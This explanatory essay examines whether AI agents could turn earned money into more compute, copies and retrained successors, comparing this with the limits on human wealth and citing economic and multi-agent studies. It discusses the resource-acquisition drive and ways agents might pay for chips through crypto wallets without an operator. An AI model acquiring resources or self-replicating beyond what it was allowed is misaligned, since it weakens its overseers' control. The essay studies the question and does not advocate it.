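# Can AI agents turn money into more compute, copies and capability without the limits that human wealth meets?

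## What does it mean for an AI agent to turn resources into more of itself?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as browsers, code and payment accounts. It runs on computer chips, and somebody has to pay for its time on them. If the agent's work earns money, that money can buy more chip time to run more copies of the agent or produce a better version of it. The new copies or better version may then earn more money. How far this process can go is an open question in economics and AI research.

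Suppose a person and an AI agent each receive an extra million dollars, and each spends it only on becoming able to do more. The person can pay for a degree, better tools, a good doctor and a few years of childcare. She can also hire people, which may well be the best use of the money, but this buys other people's time, and she still has to explain what she wants and read their reports in the same sixteen waking hours a day.

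The agent can buy running time for copies of itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether AI agents could pay their own way, cites a reported operating cost of about a dollar an hour for a model called MiniMax M2.5 under certain configurations. At that price, a million dollars would run about 114 copies nonstop for a year, each with the same trained skills as the original. A dollar an hour is a favourable figure, though. Qu and colleagues also warn that elaborate agent software can be very costly to run, and at fifty dollars an hour the same million would run only a little over two copies for the year. Even at the lower price, there is no guarantee of enough useful work for all 114 copies.

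### What the money buys

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines "compute" broadly, as the hardware, software and infrastructure needed to develop and use AI. For working out what a dollar buys, it is more useful to define compute narrowly, as processing time on AI chips, owned or rented. Sellers usually price this time per chip-hour.

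Developers spend compute in two ways. Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. During training a program adjusts an enormous set of stored numbers, the weights, over and over, until the model's outputs get better. The weights are the finished product, and whoever holds them can run the model or retrain it. Inference is the computation spent running a trained model to do work, and it ordinarily leaves the weights as they were. One running session of a model is an instance, or copy. Many instances can run from the same weights at once, much as many people can listen to the same recording at once, so a second instance costs more inference but no further training. (It does not automatically have the first one's notes or half-finished work. Somebody has to copy those over.)

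An agent is such a model plus the software that connects it to tools. Many agents pay per use to send requests to a company that holds the model's weights, instead of holding the weights themselves. These agents can buy more instances, but they can retrain the model only as far as the company sells that service. An agent that runs on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, does not have this restriction.

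"More of itself" can therefore mean more instances running at the same time, an instance that computes for longer on each problem, or a model with new weights. The phrase fits the last case only loosely, since the retrained model is a successor, not a duplicate. "Having money" is also used loosely, to mean that the agent can spend from some account or wallet, whether or not the law recognises the agent as the owner.

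People wrote about this idea before any AI agent could try it. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, classed resource acquisition as an instrumental goal for a very wide range of possible agents, meaning that they would want resources as a means to something else. Yudkowsky, in *New report*, his 2013 summary of a long paper on the subject, asked what an investment in cognition returns, whether a system can reinvest that return in making itself smarter, and whether the process then dies out or grows explosively. Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, described companies staffed by copies of their best AI workers and gave this picture a 25% chance of being roughly right.

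### The reinvestment loop, step by step

The loop begins with earning money. Qu and colleagues list freelance work, online publishing and financial trading among the things agents have already tried. This step fails when the agent cannot finish work that somebody will pay for. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark made of real freelance projects, even a leading agent completed only about 2.5% of the jobs. Models have improved since then, so the kind of failure is more informative than the percentage. Agents did well on narrow jobs such as writing code, but often failed to deliver complete, professional work in fields like 3D modelling and architectural design. Long jobs are also hard because an agent builds each step on its own earlier output, so a small mistake near the start can spoil everything after it.

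Revenue then has to cover costs. Qu and colleagues write this break-even condition as an inequality over some period, say a week:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud computing and storage + transaction fees + failures and retries

Failed attempts can turn a job that looks profitable into a loss. Suppose a job pays $10 and each attempt costs $3. If the agent succeeds on average once in four attempts, it spends $12 for each $10 payment and loses $2 per completed job. Revenue figures are therefore hard to interpret without costs. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, or ten cents a post at most. Whether it made a profit depends on what each post cost to generate. An agent that exactly covers its costs can keep running, but to grow it needs a surplus beyond what it sets aside for bad weeks.

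An agent with a surplus has to get the money to a seller of compute. It has no legal identity of its own, so it can't easily open an ordinary bank account. Qu and colleagues point to cryptocurrency wallets, which anyone holding the key can use, and to a growing number of sellers of model access and cloud computing that accept such payments. Today a human operator typically provides the accounts and the compute, in which case the purchase depends on that person's consent. The purchase can also fail because chip time costs too much or none is for sale.

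The agent then has to choose how to use the compute. The simplest option is to run more copies. Each copy adds its own inference bill for as long as it runs, and the money is wasted if the copy has no separate work to do. The agent can instead use the compute for longer thinking, usually called inference-time scaling, which means giving a model more computation while it works on a problem so that it can go through more intermediate steps before it answers. This helps with problems at the edge of what the model can solve. On a routine job it adds cost while the customer pays the same, and on a job far beyond the model it may only produce a more expensive failure.

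Training differs from both because the spending comes first and the improvement stays in the weights, so every later instance benefits. It can also go wrong in more ways. Qu and colleagues note that when agents try to update their own memory, instructions or strategies, they can lose abilities they already had. Training also needs more than compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a set of economic models of AI that speeds up AI research, lists human researchers, data, and chips for experiments among the inputs that could hold progress back. The benefit of more compute depends on how far one input can replace another. If good data is scarce and compute cannot replace it, a larger compute budget adds little.

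Then the agent, now larger or better, has to earn again. In an invented example, it spends $100 on compute and brings in $120. If it reinvests everything at the same return, it has $144 after the second round, about $173 after the third and $207 after the fourth. If the return on each dollar instead shrinks from $1.20 in the first round to $1.10, $1.05 and finally $1.00, the agent stops growing at about $139, even though it never made a loss. Qu and colleagues expect something like this shrinkage because platforms change their rules and profit opportunities decay, and they think an agent would have to keep revising its methods to stay in business.

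Cunningham and colleagues treat the same problem more generally. They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities to get the loop's strength. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% more capability raises an AI firm's revenue by 0.8%, that training compute rises in proportion to revenue, and that 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.5%. The loop's strength is then 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.4. A loop with a strength below 1 still produces growth on its own, but the growth rate falls over time. At exactly 1 the rate holds steady, as it did when $100 grew to $207. Above 1 growth speeds up without any added outside input, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

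Staying in business, growing and accelerating have separate thresholds, and evidence that a system has passed one is weak evidence about the next. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop already runs at the level of a single AI company: its models improve, its revenue rises, and it can afford more chips. For acceleration, their rough calibration covers AI's help with AI research and leaves out the loops that run through money, partly because they expect those to be slower. They estimate that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of what models can do, has lately raised research productivity by about 9%, and that self-sustaining acceleration would need at least 15%. They add that the 9% appears to be rising and that both the data and the model behind it are very uncertain.

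### Three kinds of diminishing returns

In the invented example, the return on a dollar fell from $1.20 to $1.00, with no reason given. People usually attribute such a fall to "diminishing returns", a phrase that covers several different things.

The tenth meal of the day can be as well cooked as the first, with ingredients that cost the same, but the eater is already full. This is an example of diminishing returns in satisfaction, where each extra dollar does less than the one before it to serve its owner's final goals, the things the owner wants for their own sake.

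Diminishing returns in production mean that each extra dollar of input adds less output or capability than the one before. A second carpenter at a workbench can hold the board while the first saws, but a tenth mostly waits for a turn at the vice. He adds fewer chairs than the ninth did, even if he is just as skilled and customers want chairs as much as ever. For AI agents, the equivalent might be a tenth copy working on the same small piece of software, or a tenth doubling of the time a model spends on one problem.

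The tenth coffee shop on a street can have good staff and its own machine and pour as many cups an hour as the first, but the first shop took the corner by the station, and eight others already share the remaining customers. Returns diminish here because the best opportunities are taken first, so each extra dollar invested earns less profit. A thousand copies of a good freelance AI agent would face the same problem once they had taken the best jobs on a platform.

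The revenue from a dollar of compute is the amount of work it completes multiplied by the price of that work. Adding copies can lower either one. If a dollar completes 0.6 of a job and a job pays $2, the revenue is $1.20. If the added copies run short of another input, so that a dollar completes only 0.5 of a job, revenue falls to $1.00. It also falls to $1.00 if the copies crowd the market and a job pays only $1.67. The agent earns the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. In the first, more of the missing input helps, if somebody sells it. In the second, extra output from each copy can push the price down further, so the agent needs a different line of work.

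Satisfaction isn't a factor in that multiplication. It affects whether whoever controls the money wants to continue, but it doesn't change the return on the next dollar. An owner who always wants more money can still go broke opening a tenth coffee shop, and one who has enough may turn down an investment that would have returned 20% a year.

An argument about one kind of diminishing returns therefore does not settle the others. The fact that a rich person's tenth million changes her life less than her first did is about satisfaction, and it applies to an AI agent only if the agent's goals can be fully satisfied. Even then, it gives no estimate of how much the agent could earn. Equal skill also doesn't guarantee that a thousand copies will do a thousand times the work, just as a thousand good carpenters still need enough benches and enough people who want chairs. The enormous sums that the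 world pays for work each year show how large the total market is, but not whether the tenth copy would get anything done.

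## What can a rich person not buy?

Money cannot add hours to a person's day, but the other supposed limits on what wealth does for its owner are less obvious. Rich people live longer, and they can pay for schooling, for drugs that promise sharper thinking, and for others to do almost anything they lack the time for. How much each of these helps is an empirical question, and the answer varies a good deal from one to another.

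### Hours and attention

Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, pointed out that the cost of a night at the theatre includes the money the playgoer could have earned that evening. Economists had previously counted only the price of the ticket. In his model, households combine the goods they buy with their own time to produce what they want. Seeing a play takes actors, a script, a theatre and the playgoer's time, and sleeping takes a bed, a house and time.

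A household in this model can spend no more than its wages plus its other income, such as dividends. It also has a fixed number of hours to divide between work and everything else. Because people can turn an hour of leisure into money by working, Becker merged the two limits into one:

spending on goods + (hours not worked × hourly wage) = other income + (all available hours × hourly wage)

He called the total on the right "full income". Suppose a ticket costs $60 and the evening takes three hours. For someone who earns $50 an hour, the play costs $60 + $150 = $210. For someone who earns $5,000 an hour, it costs $15,060, and the ticket is less than half a percent of that. If this second person inherits a billion dollars, her other income jumps, but she has no more hours available than before.

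A billionaire can buy back some of her time by hiring a cook, a driver and an assistant. But if chores, errands and travel take 25 of the 168 hours in her week, she can buy back at most 25 hours, and she will have done so long before she has spent her billion. Becker observed in his Nobel lecture that medical progress has lengthened lives and goods have multiplied, while a day still has 24 hours. Time therefore becomes more valuable as goods become more abundant.

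The model also predicts that a household works less when its non-wage income rises but its wage does not, because it wants more of most things and needs time to enjoy them. A higher wage has a mixed effect, because it also raises the pay lost with each hour off. The predicted effect of a fortune is close to the opposite of a reinvestment loop, in which more money leads to more work.

Some evidence on chief executives loosely fits this prediction. *Managing the Family Firm* used diaries to measure the working hours of 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries. Those who belonged to the owning family worked 9% fewer hours than hired professionals, after controlling for many differences between the executives, firms and industries. The gap was wider where executives gave up less by taking time off. Longer hours were also associated with better firm performance, and *What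 do Indian CEOs do?*, an account of the same research, reports that the difference in hours accounts for about 18% of the performance gap between family and non-family firms. Family ownership was not randomly assigned, so the family executives may differ from the professionals in other ways, but nothing here suggests that owning a company gives its head more hours to work.

Attention is scarcer than hours, since a person can give an hour to only a few things. In *CEO behavior and firm performance*, Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020) used an algorithm to sort 1,114 chief executives into two types based on their diaries. "Leaders" held high-level meetings that brought several parts of the firm together, and "managers" met individually with people from core functions. In the 2017 version of the study, the diaries covered every activity in one working week, and managers spent more of that week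 with production staff. Firms that hired leaders performed better, but only after about three years, and the researchers attribute the productivity differences to mismatches between executives and firms. An executive with thousands of employees can still meet with only a few of them on a given day, and the choice of whom to meet seems to matter to the whole firm.

### Years of life

Lifespan is the limit that money visibly extends. In *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014*, Chetty, Stepner and colleagues (2016) combined US tax records with Social Security death records to get 1.4 billion observations, each covering one person for one year. They ranked people from 1 to 100 by household income among everyone of the same age and sex, then calculated how long a 40-year-old at each rank would live if the period's death rates applied for the rest of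 their life. For people of working age, they used income from two years earlier to reduce the distortion from illnesses that cut earnings shortly before death. Their data on deaths by income stopped at age 76, so they extended the curves by assuming that death rates keep rising exponentially. They also adjusted for the racial and ethnic make-up of each income group.

Men in the richest 1% could expect to live to 87.3 and men in the poorest 1% to 72.7, a gap of 14.6 years. For women the ages were 88.9 and 78.8, a gap of 10.1 years. Most of each gap arises well below the level of great wealth. A yearly household income of $20,000 rather than $14,000 went with about 0.7 to 0.9 extra years of life, as did $224,000 rather than $161,000, and $1.95 million rather than $224,000. The last of these income differences is nearly 290 times as large as the first.

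Even this may overstate what money buys, because Chetty and colleagues measured only an association between income and life expectancy. Among people in the bottom quarter of incomes, life expectancy was lower in areas where more of them smoked, and it had no significant correlation with access to medical care. Part of the gap between rich and poor may therefore come from habits that tend to accompany a high income but aren't bought with it. The data also don't separate the very rich from the rest of the top 1%, a group with an average income of $1.95 million that includes both successful surgeons and billionaires.

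Life expectancy among the rich does rise over time. Between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy at age 40 in the top 5% by income rose by 2.34 years for men and 2.91 for women. That was roughly three times the gain that went with an almost ninefold jump in income, from $224,000 to $1.95 million. The relationship between income and life expectancy also varies by place and time. *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades*, a study of about 9.4 million people, found the same pattern of shrinking gains at higher incomes, but also found that the gradient had become steeper over time. On present evidence, a very large income buys about one more year of life than a high one, though that could change considerably if expensive new treatments slow ageing.

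### A better mind

A rich person can pay any tuition fee, but she has to attend the lectures herself. Becker cites estimates that the largest private cost of high school and college in the United States was the pay that students gave up while studying, and he used this to explain why free tuition had not removed the obstacles to going to college. For the person who earns $5,000 an hour, a 1,500-hour course costs $7.5 million in lost pay, before any fees. An adult who takes it may well learn accounting or Portuguese, but only at her own pace, and the knowledge stays in her head. If she wants ten people who can read a balance sheet, each of them has to take the course.

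Drugs would be a quicker way to improve thinking if they worked. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested three prescription stimulants that students and employees take for this purpose: methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil. They gave 40 adults aged 18 to 35 a single standard dose of each drug and a placebo, in separate sessions at least a week apart. The order varied from person to person, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken what.

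In each session the participants solved eight versions of the knapsack problem, twice each. The task is to choose the most valuable combination of items that fits within a knapsack's weight limit. An obvious method is to pack the items with the most value per unit of weight until nothing more fits. This solves the easy versions, but the hard ones require a systematic search through combinations. Bowman and colleagues chose the task because planning a delivery route or a shopping trip can be hard in a similar way.

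The participants tried harder on the drugs. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones after a placebo. They moved items in and out of the knapsack about six more times per attempt on methylphenidate and seven more on dextroamphetamine, while the increases on modafinil were too small to be statistically significant. But they still found the best solution about half the time, with no significant difference between drugs and placebo, and the average value of what they packed fell slightly. Each move also gained them less, and the drop was about as large as if the problems had become 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4.

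Bowman and colleagues traced the loss to a less systematic search. On the drugs, people's first full knapsack had less in common with the best one than it did on placebo. People whose moves were better than average on placebo also tended to be worse than average on each of the drugs, while those who were worse on placebo tended to be better. This is discouraging for people who are already good at hard problems and hope to buy an advantage.

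That trial tested one dose in 40 young adults on one kind of puzzle, so it does not show what stimulants do for a patient with an attention disorder or for somebody who has to stay awake. Other trials have found modest benefits. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* reviews a meta-analysis of methylphenidate trials in which the drug had some effect on memory but no significant effect on attention or executive function (roughly, planning and self-control). Larger doses may not help, because these drugs act largely through dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. According to *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, a review of such drugs, good thinking may need a balanced level of dopamine, with too much leading to impulsive behaviour and poorer control. Price is not the obstacle, since a student can afford the same pill as a billionaire and the billionaire gains nothing by buying more.

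### Hiring other people

The best objection to the contrast between human and AI wealth is that a rich person does not need more hours in her day or a sharper mind, because she can hire other people for their time and intelligence. For many purposes this is right. A company of several thousand engineers can design a chip that no single person could design in a lifetime.

*On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Robert Lucas, 1978) gave economists a standard way to model how far one person can extend herself by hiring people and buying capital. In the model, each firm has one manager, and its output depends on her talent and on the labour and capital she directs. Doubling the labour and capital less than doubles the output, because she has to spread the same talent over more workers and equipment. Economists call this limit the span of control. Lucas assumed the limit rather than deriving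 it from what managers do, so the model shows what follows from it but not how tight it is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's yearly revenue is $500,000 × (number of employees)^0.8 and that each employee costs $100,000 a year. One employee brings in $500,000. Ten bring in about $3.2 million, which is less than ten times as much. Hiring raises profit until the firm has 1,024 employees. Revenue is then $128 million, wages are $102.4 million and the manager keeps $25.6 million. The next recruit would add slightly less revenue than her salary, even though she is as skilled as everyone else.

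If somebody gives the manager a billion dollars, the best size for her firm is still 1,024 employees, because the formula includes her talent but not her wealth. A manager twice as talented would do best with 32,768 employees, which is how the model accounts for very large firms run by a few unusual people. The result depends heavily on the exponent. With 0.8 there is a limit, but it is far off, and with exactly 1 there would be no limit. Real owners can also oversee more people by hiring managers to supervise other managers, although the managers in each layer draw salaries and pass on only part of what they know.

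The model assumes that employees do what the firm needs, but employees have their own goals, and their employer sees only part of what they do. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, where the principal is whoever hires and the agent is whoever does the work ("agent" here doesn't mean an AI agent). Say a manager could earn his employer an extra $100,000 by giving up a month of evenings, which he values at $20,000. On a fixed salary he gets nothing for the extra work, so he doesn't do it. A 10% share of the gain would pay him $10,000, which is still too little. At 25% he does the work, but the owner keeps only $75,000, and in a lucky year she also pays him for gains he did nothing to produce. She could watch him more closely, but that would take up time she hired him to save.

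The same diary research suggests that the problem may exist at the top of firms too. *What Do CEOs Do?* (Bandiera, Guiso and colleagues, 2012) found that chief executives spent more time with people outside the firm when its corporate governance (the system by which owners oversee managers) was poor. The researchers considered this consistent with the idea that such meetings benefit the executive more, on average, than the firm. The evidence is suggestive at most, because it is correlational and some outside meetings win customers.

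A rich person can hire many experts but cannot combine their knowledge in one mind, even if every employee is perfectly loyal. Someone who knows both the chemistry and the tax law of a new factory can notice that a cheaper solvent would lose the firm a subsidy. If a chemist knows one fact and a lawyer the other, somebody has to suspect that the two facts are related, and then the chemist and the lawyer have to talk. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need such a conversation, and a hundred people form 4,950. Most pairs in an organisation never talk, and people rely on reports and meetings to share what seems important, so they miss some connections that one mind would have made.

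A rich owner can hire experts in chemistry and tax law, but she can use their reports only as far as she understands those subjects. If she lets them decide without her, they can make more decisions on her behalf, but she has less control over what they decide. Money may also be a poor way to find the few people whose judgement would be worth that trust. AI labour may help human owners get around some of these limits.

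### The fortune grows anyway

These limits don't stop a rich person's money from growing. A manager whose firm has reached its best size can invest the rest of her wealth in other people's firms. Each of those firms has its own manager with her own span of control, so the investor doesn't need to run any of them.

*Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) found that rich people in Norway earned higher returns than people with modest savings. If the best investments ran out quickly, rich people should earn lower returns. The study used tax records for all taxpayers from 2004 to 2015 to measure what each person's assets earned after inflation. Norway taxed wealth, so these records show what people owned as well as what they earned, and banks and other third parties supplied most of the figures.

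The average yearly return on financial wealth, such as deposits and shares, was −0.44% for people at the 10th percentile and 1.15% for people at the 90th. The gap was larger for returns on net worth, which adds housing and private businesses and subtracts debt. People at the 90th percentile earned 18 percentage points more than people at the 10th, or 10 points more after tax. This larger gap is harder to interpret because people near the bottom had more debts than assets, and interest payments made their returns heavily negative. Among people with positive net worth, returns still rose with wealth at every level, and they rose faster near the top, mostly because of private businesses.

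Richer people earn higher returns partly because they take more risk. In years when the stock market crashed, such as 2008, richer people earned lower returns over part of the wealth range. But returns still rose with wealth after Fagereng and colleagues adjusted for how much each person's returns fluctuated. The pattern appeared even in bank deposits, where most checking accounts paid higher rates on larger balances. Some people also earned persistently better returns than others with similar wealth and risks, which suggests skill or better information.

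The study compares different people, so it does not directly show what one person would earn on an extra dollar. A talented entrepreneur can have a high average return and no equally good use for her next million. The private businesses are also hard to value, and Fagereng and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate how steeply returns rise with wealth. Still, the evidence counts against the claim that returns must fall as a fortune grows. The average return on net worth, with each person weighted by wealth, was 3.8% a year. At that rate, a fortune doubles in about nineteen years if its owner reinvests everything, and it can keep doubling after her heirs inherit it.

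How much the owner benefits from each doubling is a separate question. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021) reported in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with a third psychologist as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they reanalyzed Killingsworth's data, in which 33,391 employed adults had answered the question "How do you feel right now?" on their phones a total of about 1.7 million times.

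They found that happiness stopped improving at about $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. They suggest that money may not relieve the miseries that remain above that income, such as bereavement or depression. For people in the middle, happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, and for the happiest 30% it rose somewhat faster above $100,000.

In a logarithmic relation, each doubling of income is associated with the same gain in happiness. Income doubles about four times between $15,000 and $250,000, and typical happiness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale over that range, so each doubling is associated with roughly 1.2 points. Doubling an income of $15,000 takes an extra $15,000 a year. If the pattern continued far enough, someone earning $10 million would need an extra $10 million a year for the same 1.2 points. An extra dollar is associated with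 about a seventeenth as much gain at $250,000 as at $15,000.

The effect is also small. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09, and Kahneman and Deaton had found that a roughly fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache. Killingsworth and colleagues compared people with different incomes and did not follow anyone who became richer, so part of this small difference may have other causes.

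### Which diminishing returns hold people back

Diminishing returns in satisfaction weaken the reason to accumulate wealth, but they set no ceiling. Happiness that rises with the logarithm of income never stops rising, and a fortune that grows at a steady rate keeps doubling. If the owner's income doubled with it every nineteen years, she would gain the same amount of happiness each time, about 1.2 points. Some people will decide that this isn't worth the effort and work less, as Becker's model would predict. Others want to fund malaria nets or outdo a rival, and their happiness is a poor guide to when they will stop.

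Diminishing returns on investment do not seem to limit the growth of most human fortunes, which are small beside the markets they are invested in. They would have to eventually, because a fortune cannot exceed the world's total wealth. Suppose a fortune of $100 billion grows by 6% a year, while the world's total wealth starts at $500 trillion and grows by 3%. The fortune would take almost three hundred years to catch up, and taxes, disputes among heirs or a bad investment would probably interrupt its growth well before then.

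The remaining limit is diminishing returns in production. A rich person's second billion may well earn her a third, but diminishing returns are severe when she spends money to make herself more capable. She still has the same hours in a day, the last $1.7 million of yearly income is associated with less than one extra year of life, and no pill in Bowman and colleagues' trial made people better at hard problems. Hiring people helps much more, but a manager can oversee only so much in any one firm, and employees increase what she can get done without increasing what she can understand.

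## How does money become more copies, and how much does each copy add?

An AI agent can pay for a second instance with the same skills and often have it working within seconds, whereas a company that hires a second chemist gets someone with a different education and their own goals. The agent's control over the new instance depends on how it pays. It can buy running time from the company that holds a model's weights, rent chips and run published weights on them, or use chips that it or its owner has bought.

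### Calls, rented chips and owned hardware

The simplest way for an agent to buy copies is to pay for the use of a company's model. The agent sends text and gets text back, and the company charges by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. To run ten copies at once, the agent sends ten streams of requests. It decides what each copy reads and works on, and it can keep the results. The company sets the prices, the rules and the number of requests it will accept, and if it closes the account, every copy stops.

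An agent that buys calls is therefore adding instances of a model that someone else owns and can withdraw. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI teams, leaves Claude Sonnet 3.7 out of two of its six benchmarks because Anthropic deprecated the model in February 2026.

An agent that rents chips can run and retrain an open-weight model, and it can keep using a version that everyone else has abandoned. But the chips' owner can switch them off, and the agent pays for every hour it rents them, even when its copies have no work.

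The cost of running copies also rises in steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs eight chips at $3 an hour each, and that those eight chips can serve 40 copies at once. The first copy costs $24 an hour and the next 39 add nothing, so the average is 60 cents an hour per copy when all 40 are busy. The forty-first copy needs another eight chips, which adds another $24 an hour. An agent with one small job would do better to pay per call for a model someone else hosts than to rent eight chips.

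An agent that buys its chips no longer depends on a company that rents them out, but it must pay the full price in advance and arrange for electricity, a building and people to replace broken parts. It also needs a person or company to hold legal title. Because that legal owner can sell the machines, buying them gives the agent more control only if the owner cooperates.

### What a copy costs

A large project from May 2026 gives a realistic price for calls to a leading model. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, used up to 64 copies of Claude to translate Bun from one programming language to another. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the copies read 5.9 billion tokens of new text, reread 72 billion tokens stored from earlier requests, and wrote 690 million. At Anthropic's prices for outside customers, this came to about $165,000, or an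 average of $2.10 per million tokens.

That average is a poor guide to other jobs, because sellers charge much less for stored text than for new text, and far more for text the model writes. The price per hour is easier to use. Each copy would have cost about $10 an hour if all 64 had run for the full eleven days, but 64 was the peak, so the actual cost was probably somewhat higher. At $10 an hour, a million dollars would run 11 copies for a year, compared with 114 at a dollar an hour.

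### Patel's automated firm

Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* makes the most ambitious case for copying. It describes a hypothetical company whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do nearly anything a person can. Once such a firm has one superb engineer, it can run a million copies and spread the cost of training over them all. It can also copy a whole team that works well together for use on a thousand projects. A human firm such as SpaceX can't copy its early staff this way.

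Patel expects copying to change management even more than labour. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for example, cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself and has to rely on filtered reports. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. A central model could then merge what the copies had learned, through written summaries or direct changes to its weights. Since every copy would pursue the firm's goals, the firm would have no principal-agent problem among its employees.

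If this is right, it removes three of the limits on a rich person who hires people: the span of control, knowledge scattered across many heads, and employees with goals of their own. In Lucas's model of the firm, the exponent on labour would be close to 1, meaning each extra worker would add about as much as the last. But Patel, who was only 25% sure of this picture, expects one principal-agent problem to get worse, because shareholders would know almost nothing compared with the AIs running their company.

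Copies don't yet merge in this way, and they mostly share what they learn by writing it down for each other. Experiments are needed to determine how close the exponent is to 1.

### Splitting one job

Take a job that needs 100 hours of work, of which 10 hours have to happen in sequence because each step uses the result of the one before. Ten copies can share the other 90 hours and finish in 10 + 9 = 19 hours. A hundred copies finish in 10.9 hours, which is 9.2 times as fast as one copy. A thousand finish only 49 minutes sooner than a hundred, and no number of copies can get below 10 hours. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists originally applied to processors. If p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and N is the number of copies:

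speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

The law limits speed, and its effect on cost depends on how the agent pays. If the agent pays per call, it pays nothing while a copy waits, so in principle a hundred copies do the job for the same price as one. If it rents a separate chip for each copy, it also pays for the time copies spend waiting, so the job takes 1,090 chip-hours instead of 100.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five copies of the same model. Each team had twenty small programming tasks, and the researchers varied how many of them depended on one another. They assigned the tasks in advance, so the copies didn't have to negotiate. For five copies, the law allows a speedup of at most 3.6 times when 90% of the work can run in parallel, 1.7 times at 50% and 1.2 times at 20%.

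The results followed that order, and teams gained almost nothing on the mostly sequential tasks. On the most parallel tasks, the typical speedup was about 2.2 times, significantly below the limit set by Amdahl's law. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no significant shortfall. How close a team gets to the limit therefore depends partly on the model.

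This ceiling applies to one job of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a mathematical model of people working with AI, offers Gustafson's law as a counterpoint. Under that law, extra processors can do more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. A hundred copies translating a hundred unrelated books don't have to wait for each other. In the paper's model, the sequential part is a person's thinking about whatever is new in a task, and adding agents doesn't speed that up.

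### The price of working together

Mieczkowski and colleagues assigned the work themselves, which removed most of the coordination. Real teams have to divide the work, and each copy has to find out what the others already know. *SquidAgent* (2026), a system that decides when parallel work is worthwhile, treats this as a separate overhead. A single agent explores a task once and reuses what it learns, while parallel workers each have to rediscover the same conventions and decisions before they can do anything useful.

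Kim, Gu and colleagues measured the effect of coordination in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers; in the second, they debated; in the third, a coordinator handed out and checked the work; and in the fourth, agents had a coordinator but could also talk directly to each other. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

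On financial analysis, a single agent solved 34.9% of tasks and a team with a coordinator solved 63.1%. One agent could read the regulatory news while another went through company filings. On a planning task in the game *Minecraft*, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which solved 56.8%. A team whose agents worked separately solved 17.0%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stones and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although both were already in plain view, and used its budget on messages. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results ranged from an 81% gain to a 70% loss.

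Using a team also tended to lower performance when a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was less left to gain and the agents' messages still used compute. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and one kind of team built on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also found that, on questions that require combining several facts, one agent matched or beat five kinds of team with the same thinking budget, unless it had trouble using the text in its context.

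Kim, Gu and colleagues gave each attempt an average of only 4,800 tokens of reasoning, and a team had to split that budget among its members, so each had very little to reason with. Their comparison therefore can't show how much a team would gain from a larger total budget.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, which they call the efficient range. That label overstates the result, because total token use rose with every increase in team size and the experiment didn't measure the quality of the applications.

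Better software can prevent some of this wasted work. In scripted tests, *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) found that when n agents rewrote the same file at the same time, they produced n − 1 conflicts. A warning system didn't help, because each warning arrived after the edit. A planner that scheduled the edits in advance prevented all conflicts with up to 32 agents. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) reported that a shared task list, on which agents reserve jobs, cut the share of duplicated work from 78% to zero.

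How much each copy adds also depends on how the work is divided. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), Claude Code's built-in agent teams were the fastest of the existing methods on one benchmark but passed the fewest tests. A method that assigned interdependent files to the same agent took about half as long as working in sequence and passed more tests. Once an agent has bought or written a planner that does this, every copy it adds later can use it. But no planner can shorten work that has to happen in sequence.

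### Many tries at one problem

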